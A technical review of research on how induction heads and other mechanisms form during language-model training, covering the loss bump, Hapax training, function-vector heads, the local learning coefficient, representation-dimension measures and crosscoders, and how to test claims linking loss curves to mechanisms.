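TLD = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

L₅₀ and L₅₀₀ are the average losses on the 50th and 500th tokens of a context. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference L₅₀ − L₅₀₀ rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

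Heads with high prefix-matching scores and the bump in the loss appeared in the same window of training. The bump was the only part of the loss curve where the decline did not steadily slow down. One-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

The losses on individual tokens also fit the explanation. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, one model became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that appears several times. It became worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", where a model that has just learned to copy should wrongly predict "Dursley" because that name followed "Mrs" earlier.

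The timing of the change is known only roughly for the full-scale models, because the researchers saved them only at doublings of the step count. One checkpoint was at 2.1 billion tokens and, for most of these models, the next was at about 4.3 billion. The small models had 200 checkpoints each, but in them the change came earlier and overlapped with the learning-rate warm-up. The warm-up can't be the whole cause, because the one-layer models had the same warm-up and no bump. Each model also had only one run, and all the models trained on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order.

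To get beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. They let each head mix the key k at position j with the key from the position before:

k_j → σ(α)·k_j + (1 − σ(α))·k_(j−1)

The function σ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1, and training sets α. With these "smeared keys", an attention head can find the position that holds C by looking for its predecessor B, without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it sooner than before. As Barez and colleagues point out, this is evidence about how the ability develops, which researchers can't get by ablating heads in a finished model. However, smeared keys make it easier to learn anything that depends on pairs of neighbouring tokens, not only induction.

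The researchers also ablated heads one at a time in the small models, running more than 50,000 ablations. In the small models without MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference. The researchers did no ablations on the full-scale models, so they rated their evidence for those models as weaker.

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
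|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Later papers often cite this work for a single conclusion, but it contains three claims that need different evidence:

- The bump in the loss marks the formation of induction heads.
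- Induction heads cause the rise in the token-loss difference.
- Induction heads underlie in-context learning in general.

### Does the bump mark induction heads forming?

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied how the circuit forms in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Each training sequence showed two images of handwritten characters with randomly assigned labels, then repeated one of the images, and the model had to give its label. The loss stayed for a long time near ln 2 (0.69 nats), the loss from guessing between the two labels in the prompt. It then dropped to nearly zero as the model formed induction heads.

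Using a method they call clamping, the researchers fixed some of the circuit's computations in their correct final form from the first step of training, so the model had to learn only the rest.

| Supplied from the start | Resulting loss curve |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token head | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
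| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token head and copying | Nearly smooth decline |
| Previous-token head and matching | Smooth decline |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the circuit has three parts: a previous-token head, a step that matches the current token to an earlier one, and a step that copies the token that followed the earlier one. Each part improves smoothly when the other two are in place, but learning all three together produces a plateau and then a drop in the loss. The two-weight product model of a plateau shows the same effect with two factors instead of three. The drop therefore comes closer to the circuit's completion than to its beginning.

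Clamping also helped explain the timing of the drop. Increasing the number of character classes made only matching slower to learn, while increasing the number of labels made only copying slower. Both changes delayed the drop in the full model, so no one could tell from the delay alone which part had been slow.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out the order mathematically for a simplified two-layer model. They proved that, starting from zero weights, training can change the model in only 19 independent ways. In their experiments, just three of these accounted for the induction head. Under further assumptions, the three always emerge in the same order:

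1. The output layer learns to use whatever the second attention layer retrieves. Before training, this is an average over the whole context, which contains a little of the right answer. With N item-label pairs in the context, this stage takes time proportional to N.
2. The second layer learns to match the query to the right item. It depends on a very weak signal from the untrained first layer, so this takes time proportional to N².
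3. The first layer learns to attend to the preceding item. The signal is now strong, so this follows quickly.

Doubling the number of pairs should therefore make the whole process take about four times as long. The proof assumes that inputs don't overlap at all and that the query always refers to the last pair. The order may well differ in real text, where a previous-token head is useful for other things, such as joining fragments of words.

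In real language models, a longer context seems to have the opposite effect on the number of steps. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with many combinations of batch size B (sequences per step) and context size C (tokens per sequence). The step at which prefix-matching scores began to rise was approximately

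U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Varying model size from 50 million to 7 billion parameters made no significant difference. The two results on context length don't necessarily conflict. In Muşat and colleagues' task, a longer context only adds wrong answers to choose from, and the model gets feedback on one token per sequence. In ordinary text, a longer context gives the model more repetition and more tokens to learn from at each step. Aoyama and colleagues found that repetition affected how fast induction heads strengthened after they appeared, but not when they appeared. No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

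For the Pythia models, which train on about 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, the formula gives step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. This is plausible as a starting point, since other researchers found well-formed induction heads in Pythia at about 2 billion tokens. For Olsson and colleagues' small models, the formula gives only about 0.4 billion tokens, which seems too early. Those models' contexts were four times longer than any in Aoyama and colleagues' experiments on context size, and the slow warm-up may have delayed the formation of the heads. The formula is probably reliable only for training setups similar to those used to derive it.

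The abruptness also depends on the design of attention. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) analyses how a single attention head learns to copy the previous token. The loss drops discontinuously at about 300 training examples with ordinary softmax attention, but falls continuously with linear attention, a simpler variant. The loss is plotted against the size of the training set rather than over one model's training, but the result suggests that similar copying mechanisms can form with or without a sharp drop.

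### Training without a reward for copying

The most direct test of the bump removed the benefit of copying. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text. They trained one normally and, for the other, left out the loss on every token that an induction head could predict. A token is predictable in this sense if it has already followed the same preceding token earlier in the context. In A B C A B C, for example, the second B and the second C don't count towards the loss, but the second A does, because A had not followed C before.

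This method is called Hapax, after *hapax legomena*, the linguists' term for words that appear only once in a text. The model still receives every token as input, but 31.7% of them do not count toward the loss.

The bump disappeared. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 attention heads suddenly reached prefix-matching scores above 80%, while only one did in the Hapax model, and its rise was gradual. On repeated random tokens at the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy was 66% lower than the normal model's.

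Leaving out almost a third of the loss might have slowed training in general. To check this, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model for 5,000 steps with the same number of tokens left out of the loss at random. It copied random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the Hapax model. The drop in copying therefore came from the type of token left out. These figures also suggest that the Hapax model recovered some ability to copy later in training, so the method weakens copying without eliminating it.

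Together with the smeared keys and the one-layer models, this is strong evidence that the bump comes from learning to copy. The evidence that it comes from induction heads in particular is slightly weaker. In an earlier attempt, Şahin and colleagues penalized the attention pattern of induction heads. Prefix-matching scores fell, but the model still learned to copy random sequences by reading the information from a neighbouring position. Researchers do find induction heads when they look for them in ordinary training, but the loss depends on the copying and not on how the model does it.

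Changing the training data also changes when the heads form. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) identified the training samples that most influenced induction heads in Pythia models. Removing or adding a small fraction of these samples substantially changed how the heads emerged, while doing the same with random samples had no effect. Repetitive, structured text such as LaTeX and XML was especially influential. Şahin and colleagues also cite *Patterning* (2026), which found that giving some tokens more or less weight could speed up, delay or prevent the circuit's formation in a model with 3 million parameters.

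### Why copying shows in the average at all

The one-token-in-a-thousand skill in the earlier example lowered the aggregate loss by only 0.002 nats. Copying is different because almost a third of the tokens in Şahin and colleagues' training data were predictable from an earlier pair. If learning to copy lowers the loss on those tokens by an average of just 0.5 nats, the aggregate loss falls by

0.317 × 0.5 ≈ 0.16 nats

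The effect is about 80 times that of the rarer skill. The loss on names, technical terms, code and formatting also falls at the same time, because one circuit can copy all of them.

The validation losses at step 5,000 also support this. The normal model had a loss of 2.67 nats, the model with random omissions 2.70 and the Hapax model 3.76. If the whole gap of 1.09 nats between the normal and Hapax models came from predictable tokens, it would amount to 3.4 nats on each of them. However, this figure overstates the value of copying, because Hapax training also discourages copying. Whenever the current token has appeared before, the next token, if it counts toward the loss, differs from those that followed the earlier occurrences. A model that avoids repeating those continuations will therefore do better in training but much worse on ordinary text.

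The bump is therefore a poor guide to how other abilities will appear in the loss curve. Olsson and colleagues note that the emergence of arithmetic, for example, would have a microscopic effect on the curve. An ability would produce a similar bump only if it applied as widely as copying and developed as quickly.

### Do induction heads cause the rise in the token-loss difference?

Copying should help more at the 500th token than at the 50th, because there is more earlier text to copy from. Two additional pairs of runs by Şahin and colleagues are consistent with this. The normal model's token-loss difference rose to a peak of 0.45 nats at step 1,600 and then settled at 0.42, while the Hapax model's difference stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative.

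The normal model's sudden rise disappeared when the measure was recalculated using only positions where copying could not have predicted the token. The two models then did not differ significantly. The jump in the standard measure therefore consists mostly of copying. Along with the ablations in small models, this makes a good case that induction heads cause most of the jump.

But a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model have nearly the same token-loss difference after the bump, although the larger one is far better at using its prompt. Olsson and colleagues found that the large models gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a context, which the token-loss difference excludes because it starts at the 50th token.

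The token-loss difference can improve when a model gets worse. In small attention-only models, ablating most heads other than induction heads increased the difference. Suppose an ablation raises the loss at token 50 from 3.0 to 3.5 nats and the loss at token 500 from 2.6 to 2.9. The model is worse at both positions, but the difference has risen from 0.4 to 0.6. Olsson and colleagues suggest that damage to ordinary prediction leaves more tokens that in-context learning can help predict.

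### Do they underlie in-context learning in general?

Most people who talk about in-context learning mean few-shot learning, in which a model sees several examples of a task in its prompt and completes a new one. If the prompt contains "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the answer is Cairo, which no head can copy from the prompt. Researchers call such tasks abstractive, and they call a task extractive if its answer appears in the prompt.

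In 2023, two teams found another mechanism that could explain few-shot learning. Some attention heads produce a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. To find these heads, researchers average each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then insert this average into a prompt whose example answers have been shuffled, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. The heads whose averages raise it most are called function-vector heads.

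Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, taking the top 2% of heads by each score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. The scores were still related. Function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high on function-vector scores.

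This correlation complicates ablation, because disabling the heads with the highest induction scores also disables some that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore used ablation with exclusion, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. They tested few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks.

In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads did much more, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. The token-loss difference, however, depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters. The earlier studies and this one could therefore both be right about what they measured.

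Ablation can underestimate the importance of a component that has backups. In Singh and colleagues' small model, which had eight heads in its second layer, accuracy was about 98% both without the strongest induction head and with only that head. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this risk by removing up to 20% of all heads at once. A more serious limitation is that exclusion leaves in place the heads that score highly on both measures. If such a head contributes to few-shot learning, the experiment can't show which of its two functions is responsible.

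How much in-context learning depends on induction heads also varies with the task and the architecture. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences whose structure they had to learn from the prompt. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did only somewhat better. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) used ablation with exclusion on models that gain layers during training or pass through the same layers repeatedly. Induction heads mattered more to these models' few-shot performance than to an ordinary model's.

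### A stepping stone?

A model might need induction heads earlier in training even if it hardly uses them for few-shot learning once training is finished. In the seven Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt followed through training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up carrying function vectors started with high induction scores that later declined, while no head changed in the other direction.

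Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. They also consider another explanation, that some heads perform both functions throughout and their induction scores fall only because they take on more functions. This second explanation does not easily account for function-vector heads with low induction scores, because removing those heads substantially hurts few-shot performance. But the first doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

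An experiment with the Hapax model comes close to this test. Şahin and colleagues gave it and the normal model 34 abstractive tasks, with five examples in each prompt. In the standard version, the correct answer could appear among the examples, as often happens when a task has few possible answers. In a second version, they excluded the correct answer from the examples.

| Type of task | Normal, standard | Hapax, standard | Normal, answer excluded | Hapax, answer excluded |
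|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8 tasks) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Whole sentences or passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The Hapax model was nearly as accurate as the normal one on the standard test. On the version where the answer was not in the prompt, it was more accurate, and both models began to improve at about the same point in training. The Hapax model also developed function-vector heads, and its few-shot performance depended on them. It did much worse on extractive tasks, as expected. For example, it correctly repeated the first of three words 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the normal model.

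These results are good evidence that abstractive learning doesn't need the sudden formation of induction heads. They are weaker evidence that the Hapax model learns tasks better, because each version of the test favours a different model. In a few-shot prompt, the same punctuation often comes before every answer, so repeating an earlier answer is a kind of continuation that Hapax training teaches a model to avoid. This hurts the Hapax model when the right answer is already in the prompt and helps it otherwise.

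One task was to match musicians with their instruments, with only four possible answers. The normal model got 23.9% right on the standard test, roughly what it could get by guessing at random, and 0.0% when the right answer was missing from the examples, so it was probably just copying from them. The Hapax model got 1.4% and 3.5% on the same two tests. Neither model showed much sign of knowing the answers.

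The same bias probably explains the poor results on whole sentences, where tasks such as classifying sentiment or news topics also have few possible answers. Without these three tasks, the standard averages would be 18.8% for the normal model and 20.4% for the Hapax model. The tasks on word forms and translation are a fairer comparison, since excluding the answer hardly changes the scores. The Hapax model did better on both, although avoiding repetition may have helped it there too. The translation scores, 4% and 6%, are too low to support much of a conclusion about either model.

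The main comparison uses one run of each model. Şahin and colleagues trained two more pairs with different seeds, on different hardware and at a different numerical precision, and saw similar patterns. They also trained a pair with 2.8 billion parameters. In that pair, the Hapax model scored higher than the normal model on the standard test (25.2% against 23.0%) but was again worse on whole sentences (23.2% against 41.2%). All of these models are small by current standards. The main runs also stopped at step 19,900, soon after the point where function-vector heads appeared in Yin and Steinhardt's Pythia models. With longer training, the two models' abilities might diverge.

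The normal and Hapax models, each with a billion parameters, also seem to reach similar scores in different ways. Disabling two previous-token heads reduced the normal model's accuracy almost to zero. The Hapax model's accuracy declined more gradually as the researchers disabled more of these heads. A normal model may therefore rely heavily on part of the induction circuit for few-shot learning, even though a model trained differently can reach similar scores with less of it.

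### Copying concepts

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads in large models not only copy literally but also complete approximate patterns, where the earlier tokens are only similar to the current ones. In their largest model, they found a head that could follow a text through English, French and German, attending to the word in one language whose translation should come next in another. It had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 on random tokens, so it met their definition of an induction head, but its copying score was only 0.20. Another head matched lines that followed the same template, even when the words were different.

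Researchers have since identified concept induction heads, which copy a word's meaning rather than its exact tokens. The Hapax method largely doesn't suppress this kind of copying. If "dog" appears in English and later in French, the French tokens still count towards the loss because they differ from the English ones. The Hapax model had about the same concept-head scores as the normal model. Its results are therefore evidence that the burst of literal copying isn't necessary, but they don't rule out the broader hypothesis.

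A stricter version of Hapax comes closer to testing it. Şahin and colleagues also left out the loss on tokens that were merely similar to an earlier continuation, which removed 52.5% of the training signal. Copying of random sequences fell by 89%. Accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9% on the standard test and 12.8% with the answer excluded, both below the normal model's accuracy, although translation improved to 7.9%. This could mean that approximate copying matters for most few-shot tasks, or that the model had too little left to learn from. Training a model with a random 52.5% of tokens left out of the loss could help separate these explanations, but the researchers ran their random control only at 31.7%.

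## Internal measurements set beside the loss curve

Researchers could test the link between the bump and induction heads because they already knew which circuit to look for. Researchers in developmental interpretability try to find internal changes without knowing this in advance. They measure some internal property of a network at many checkpoints, divide training into stages at the points where the property's trend changes, and then investigate what the network learned in each stage. The extra work is useful only if the stages match real changes that the loss curve doesn't show.

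The most developed version of this approach uses the local learning coefficient (LLC), which comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe.

### What the LLC measures

Suppose training has reached a minimum of the loss, at weights w*. Some nearby weights are almost as good. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks towards zero,

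V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · [ln(1/ε)]^(m−1)

Here λ is the LLC, c is a constant and m is a whole number. In simple cases m is 1, so the last factor disappears and halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ). A low λ means the volume shrinks slowly, because many changes to the weights leave the loss almost the same.

If a network had one weight w and its loss were w², the loss would be below ε for weights between −√ε and √ε, so λ would be 1/2. If the loss were w⁴, λ would be 1/4. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. In the two-weight model of a plateau, every a and b with ab = s fit the target perfectly, so the loss rises in only one direction and λ is 1/2, as if the model had a single weight. The LLC is therefore something like half the effective number of weights. It doesn't measure steepness, since a loss of 100w² has the same λ as w².

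Nobody can calculate V(ε) for a real network, so Edmund Lau and colleagues proposed estimating λ by sampling:

λ̂ = nβ · [mean of L(w) − L(w*)]

The mean is over weights w drawn with probability proportional to exp[−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²], where n is the number of data samples, β controls how strongly the draws favour low loss, and γ controls how close they stay to w*. The sampler starts at w*, and each update combines a small step down the slope of the loss, a pull back towards w* and a random step. If most directions are flat, the random steps hardly raise the loss and the estimate is low. For one weight with loss kw² and no pull (γ = 0), the mean loss is 1/(2nβ) whatever k is, so the estimate is 1/2, which is the correct value.

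### When a worse fit wins

Singular learning theory describes a Bayesian learner, which gives every setting of the weights a probability and updates these probabilities as data arrives. How much probability ends up near a particular minimum depends on its free energy, whose leading terms are

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

Almost all the probability goes to the region with the lowest F. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.30 and an LLC of 5, and solution B has a loss of 0.29 and an LLC of 20. With 10,000 samples, F is 3,046 for A and 3,084 for B, so A is more probable despite its higher loss. With 20,000 samples, F is 6,050 for A and 5,998 for B, so B is more probable. The two values of F are equal when 0.01n = 15 ln n, at roughly 14,400 samples. If we ignore the smaller terms of F, the odds shift from 9 to 1 in favor of A to 9 to 1 in favor of B within about 500 samples.

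On a loss curve, this switch would be a fall of 0.01 nats, which is easy to miss. The LLC would quadruple.

### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for such changes in two models. One was a language model (LM) with about 3 million parameters, two layers and no MLPs. The other had about 50,000 parameters and did linear regression (LR), working out a linear rule from examples in its prompt. The researchers estimated the LLC throughout training, smoothed the resulting curve, and marked a stage boundary wherever the smoothed curve was momentarily flat. They then searched for changes in each model's behaviour and internals.

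| Stage | Steps | Main changes | Is the end of the stage clear in the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow which | No |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common longer sequences and starts using position | No |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form | No |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and the token-loss difference rises | No |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples | Yes |
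| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples | Yes |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many scaling weights near the output go to zero | No |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | Gets still worse on large inputs; the collapse spreads to earlier layers | No |

Each model also had a fifth stage, in which the researchers found no significant change.

The regression model's third and fourth stages give the best reason to look beyond the loss. The loss kept falling during these stages because the model was improving on typical inputs, even as it became less reliable on unusual ones. The LLC also fell sharply, which Hoogland and colleagues suspect was partly because the output no longer depended on many of the weights.

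In the language model, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to work together during LM2, before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably changed. No breakdown of the loss could have shown this. But the researchers detected several of the other changes by measuring the loss on selected tokens, such as the last token of a common phrase or the 500th token of a context. For those changes, the LLC was mainly useful for showing when in training to look.

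### One head at a time

Researchers can split the LLC much as they split the loss. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) let the sampler change only one head's weights, which gives an LLC for that head. They could also calculate the loss on one kind of data, such as code.

They applied this to the 16 heads of the same small language model. When they automatically clustered the heads by their LLC curves, the groups matched the functions they had identified separately, using attention patterns and ablations. In the second layer, heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction, ended with lower LLCs than heads that had memorised many common sequences.

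The two induction heads had nearly identical LLCs on ordinary text, but one had a higher LLC on code. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code. When they ablated it, the model's worst-affected predictions did tend to involve punctuation and special characters.

The refined LLC also led the researchers to a new circuit. Some first-layer heads seemed to be losing information about simple sequences, but ablation showed that they still mattered for predicting sequences. The researchers suspected that these heads had begun to pass information to the second layer, and tested this by disrupting only what the heads sent to a second-layer head that matches brackets. The results supported their hypothesis. The loss on nested brackets rose, starting at about the point in training when they expected the change. By the end of training, the same disruption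 had little effect on brackets that weren't nested.

*Structural Inference* (2025), from the same research programme, introduced a measurement called a susceptibility, which links heads to individual tokens. The sampler varies one head's weights, and researchers record whether the changes that raise the overall loss also raise the loss on a given token by more than average. If they do, the head probably helps to predict that token, whereas if they lower the token's loss relative to the average, the head probably hinders that prediction. This measurement picked out the induction circuit in the small language model.

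In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) gave each token a profile of 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and mapped tokens with similar profiles close together. Tokens that the model could predict by induction separated from the others as the induction circuit formed. The maps also showed a group of spaces and line breaks, which the researchers attribute to a previously unnoticed mechanism for counting spaces. Such maps can distort distances, but averages of the original susceptibilities showed the same developments, and the maps looked similar for four random seeds.

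*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extended the method to a Pythia model with 14 million parameters and found responses to hundreds of patterns, from basic syntax to mathematical notation.

### How many dimensions a model uses

Other researchers measure activations instead of the loss landscape. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, estimated how many dimensions a model's representations effectively use:

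RankMe = d^H

Here d is the number of directions and H is the spectral entropy from the grokking experiments. If the variation is spread equally over 100 directions, RankMe is 100.

In Pythia and OLMo-2 models, RankMe fell quickly at the start of training, then grew two- to threefold, and then fell again, while the loss declined almost steadily throughout. As RankMe grew, the Pythia models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short sequences in the training data. Their accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly after this match had levelled off. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, rose in both periods. RankMe's change from growth to decline therefore roughly separates two kinds of learning that the loss curve does not distinguish.

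It is much less clear that the turns reflect new mechanisms. The initial collapse coincides with the learning-rate warm-up. Li and colleagues also reproduced all three phases in a model that had no attention and was linear apart from its final softmax. The phases appeared there as long as tokens differed in frequency and the model had fewer dimensions than tokens. Seeing the same phases in a transformer is therefore no evidence that a circuit has formed.

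RankMe may also reflect directions that matter little for a task. When the researchers removed the ten directions with the most variation from Pythia-1B's representations, its accuracy on SciQ went from 84% to 85%. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 23%. They take this as a reason to measure all the directions together. They describe their findings as primarily correlational.

### Following features across checkpoints

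Features are closer to what researchers mean by a mechanism. To extract them, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A crosscoder can do this for many checkpoints at once, using one dictionary for all of them. Each feature has a separate vector at each checkpoint, and the vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present there.

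In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B. Some features were present in the untrained networks and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and some gradually.

Pythia 160M's loss fell fastest before most of its features began to form. Nearly seven eighths of the drop over the first 10,000 steps came in the first 1,000. Ge and colleagues attribute the early fall to the models learning simple statistics. The models' predictions quickly approached the true frequencies of single tokens and token pairs, while the loss approached the entropy of those distributions. However, a crosscoder is designed to find only features that are active on few tokens, so it could miss other kinds of internal change.

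Step 1,000 is also an approximate date, because Pythia's checkpoints are hundreds of steps apart at that point, and the learning-rate warm-up is still under way.

The crosscoder also found features that respond to repeated sequences, but using these alone to date the induction circuit would place it far too late. In Pythia 6.9B, they appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, although induction heads form in most Pythia models at around step 1,000. The features may reflect more specialised uses of copying, or the crosscoder may have missed earlier ones because it read only one middle layer.

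Ge and colleagues checked that the features matter. On three simple tasks, removing a few tens of features destroyed the model's performance, and keeping only a few tens largely preserved it. In one task, where the model had to choose the right verb after phrases like "The teachers near the desk", the feature that contributed most changed as training went on.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, found similar turnover in Pythia-1B. The model's accuracy on verb agreement passed 90% by 4 billion training tokens and stayed stable, but a feature for the word "man" mattered for the task at 1 billion tokens, barely mattered at 4 billion, and mattered again at 286 billion. In OLMo-1B, accuracy mostly levelled off at 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing until training ended at 3 trillion.

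### Is the LLC estimate local?

The definition of the LLC assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, but a network in training usually isn't at one. The estimate also depends on the sampler's settings. For example, if the pull towards w* is too weak, the sampler can move to a solution with lower loss, and the estimate then no longer describes w*. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that it is surprising the method works far from a minimum, but they point out that a strong enough pull gave stable estimates throughout training, and that Lau and colleagues' estimator recovered the correct value in cases where it was known.

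In their study of single heads, Wang and colleagues can't guarantee that LLC estimates for transformers are accurate, but they expect the estimates to rank the heads correctly. The match between their clusters and the heads' functions supports this for one small model. But a correct ranking at one checkpoint isn't enough to locate stage boundaries, because if the sampler's error changes during training, it could create a plateau in the LLC curve or hide one.

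In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) provide the most demanding test so far. They used interventions to identify 26 of Pythia-1B's 144 heads and MLPs as a circuit for matching brackets, then measured the loss landscape around every component at all 154 checkpoints.

With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. A pull strong enough to prevent this determined almost the entire estimate. Ji and colleagues therefore measured only changes that preserve the predictions. Within that region, the estimate depended almost entirely on the curvature of the loss, and everything else typically contributed about 0.03%.

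This seems to conflict with Hoogland and colleagues' argument that the LLC detects more than curvature. In their regression model, two common summaries of curvature missed three of the four stage boundaries. But those summaries depend mainly on the steepest directions, while the LLC estimate roughly counts all directions steeper than some threshold. So their comparison doesn't show that the LLC contains information missing from the full set of curvatures.

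Ji and colleagues found no gap between directions that matter and directions that don't, so the count depends on where the sampler's settings put the threshold. Over part of the range they studied, lowering the threshold 100-fold raised the estimate about 16-fold.

They also compared changes in this count with changes in how much ablating each component affected the predictions. The typical correlation was 0.47 for components outside the circuit but only 0.09 for those inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a component already in the circuit becomes more important by producing stronger outputs along directions that already matter. Total curvature correlated more strongly, at 0.56 inside the circuit, but much of that correlation reflected a trend shared by the whole model. These results come from one model and one artificial task, but they suggest that a circuit may still be developing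 when the LLC is flat.

### Matching stages to events

The LLC of a whole network is a single number, like the loss, so very different mechanisms can share the same value. Hoogland and colleagues present the LLC as a way to detect a change without knowing the mechanism in advance, unlike the progress measures for grokking, which require that knowledge. They say that researchers must still interpret whatever it detects. Refined LLCs and susceptibilities reduce this ambiguity by replacing one number with many.

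Hoogland and colleagues first found the stages and then looked for changes that fitted them, so some of the matches could be coincidences. The stage boundaries also depend on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance for what counts as flat, and whether the time axis is linear or logarithmic.

The researchers reply that, once they fix these choices, the procedure finds the boundaries without further judgement. It found the first four language-model stages in all five runs with different seeds, and all five regression stages in another five runs. They also reported finding nothing in the last stage of each model, which suggests that they didn't count just any change as a match. But as with the repeated Pythia runs, agreement between seeds doesn't show what caused the stages.

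### Borrowing from Bayesian theory

Ordinary training isn't Bayesian, because it follows one set of weights rather than spreading probability over all possible sets. The n in the free-energy formula also counts data samples, not training steps. Hoogland and colleagues call the connection between Bayesian learning and ordinary training an analogy and say it remains to be understood. To support the analogy, they cite experiments on small autoencoders in which both kinds of learning switched rapidly between solutions, with sudden changes in the estimated LLC.

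The theory also fits some stages better than others. In a standard transition, such as the switch from A to B, the loss falls and the LLC rises. But the LLC fell during LM3, LR3 and LR4. Hoogland and colleagues note that a lower LLC at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, though they consider a full explanation an open problem.

The LLC could still be a useful measurement if the analogy failed, just as RankMe is useful without any theory of why it changes. The analogy matters more when researchers use it to control training. *Patterning* describes selecting which of two algorithms a network learns for balancing parentheses by changing the training data to target their LLCs. The method assumes that ordinary training finds the solutions a Bayesian learner would favour. Its success is evidence for that assumption, though only on a small artificial task.

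## How to test a claim that runs from the curve to a mechanism

Five kinds of evidence can support a claim that a particular mechanism caused a particular drop in the loss. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. Coincidence in time. The mechanism formed at about the same time as the drop. This is mainly a reason to look further.
2. Recurrence. The mechanism and the drop appear together in runs with different random seeds and different data. This makes luck unlikely, but anything the runs share, such as a learning-rate schedule, could still have caused both.
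3. Ablation at a checkpoint. Disabling the mechanism makes the relevant predictions worse.
4. Intervention on formation. Researchers prevent, delay or speed up the mechanism during training, and the drop disappears or moves with it. Smeared keys and Hapax training are examples.
5. Prediction in advance. Researchers use the claim to work out what will happen in a new run, write it down, and turn out to be right.

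A correct forecast supports a mechanism only if rival explanations would have led to a different forecast. Biderman and colleagues point out that extrapolating from earlier runs can give the right answer even if nobody knows why the property develops.

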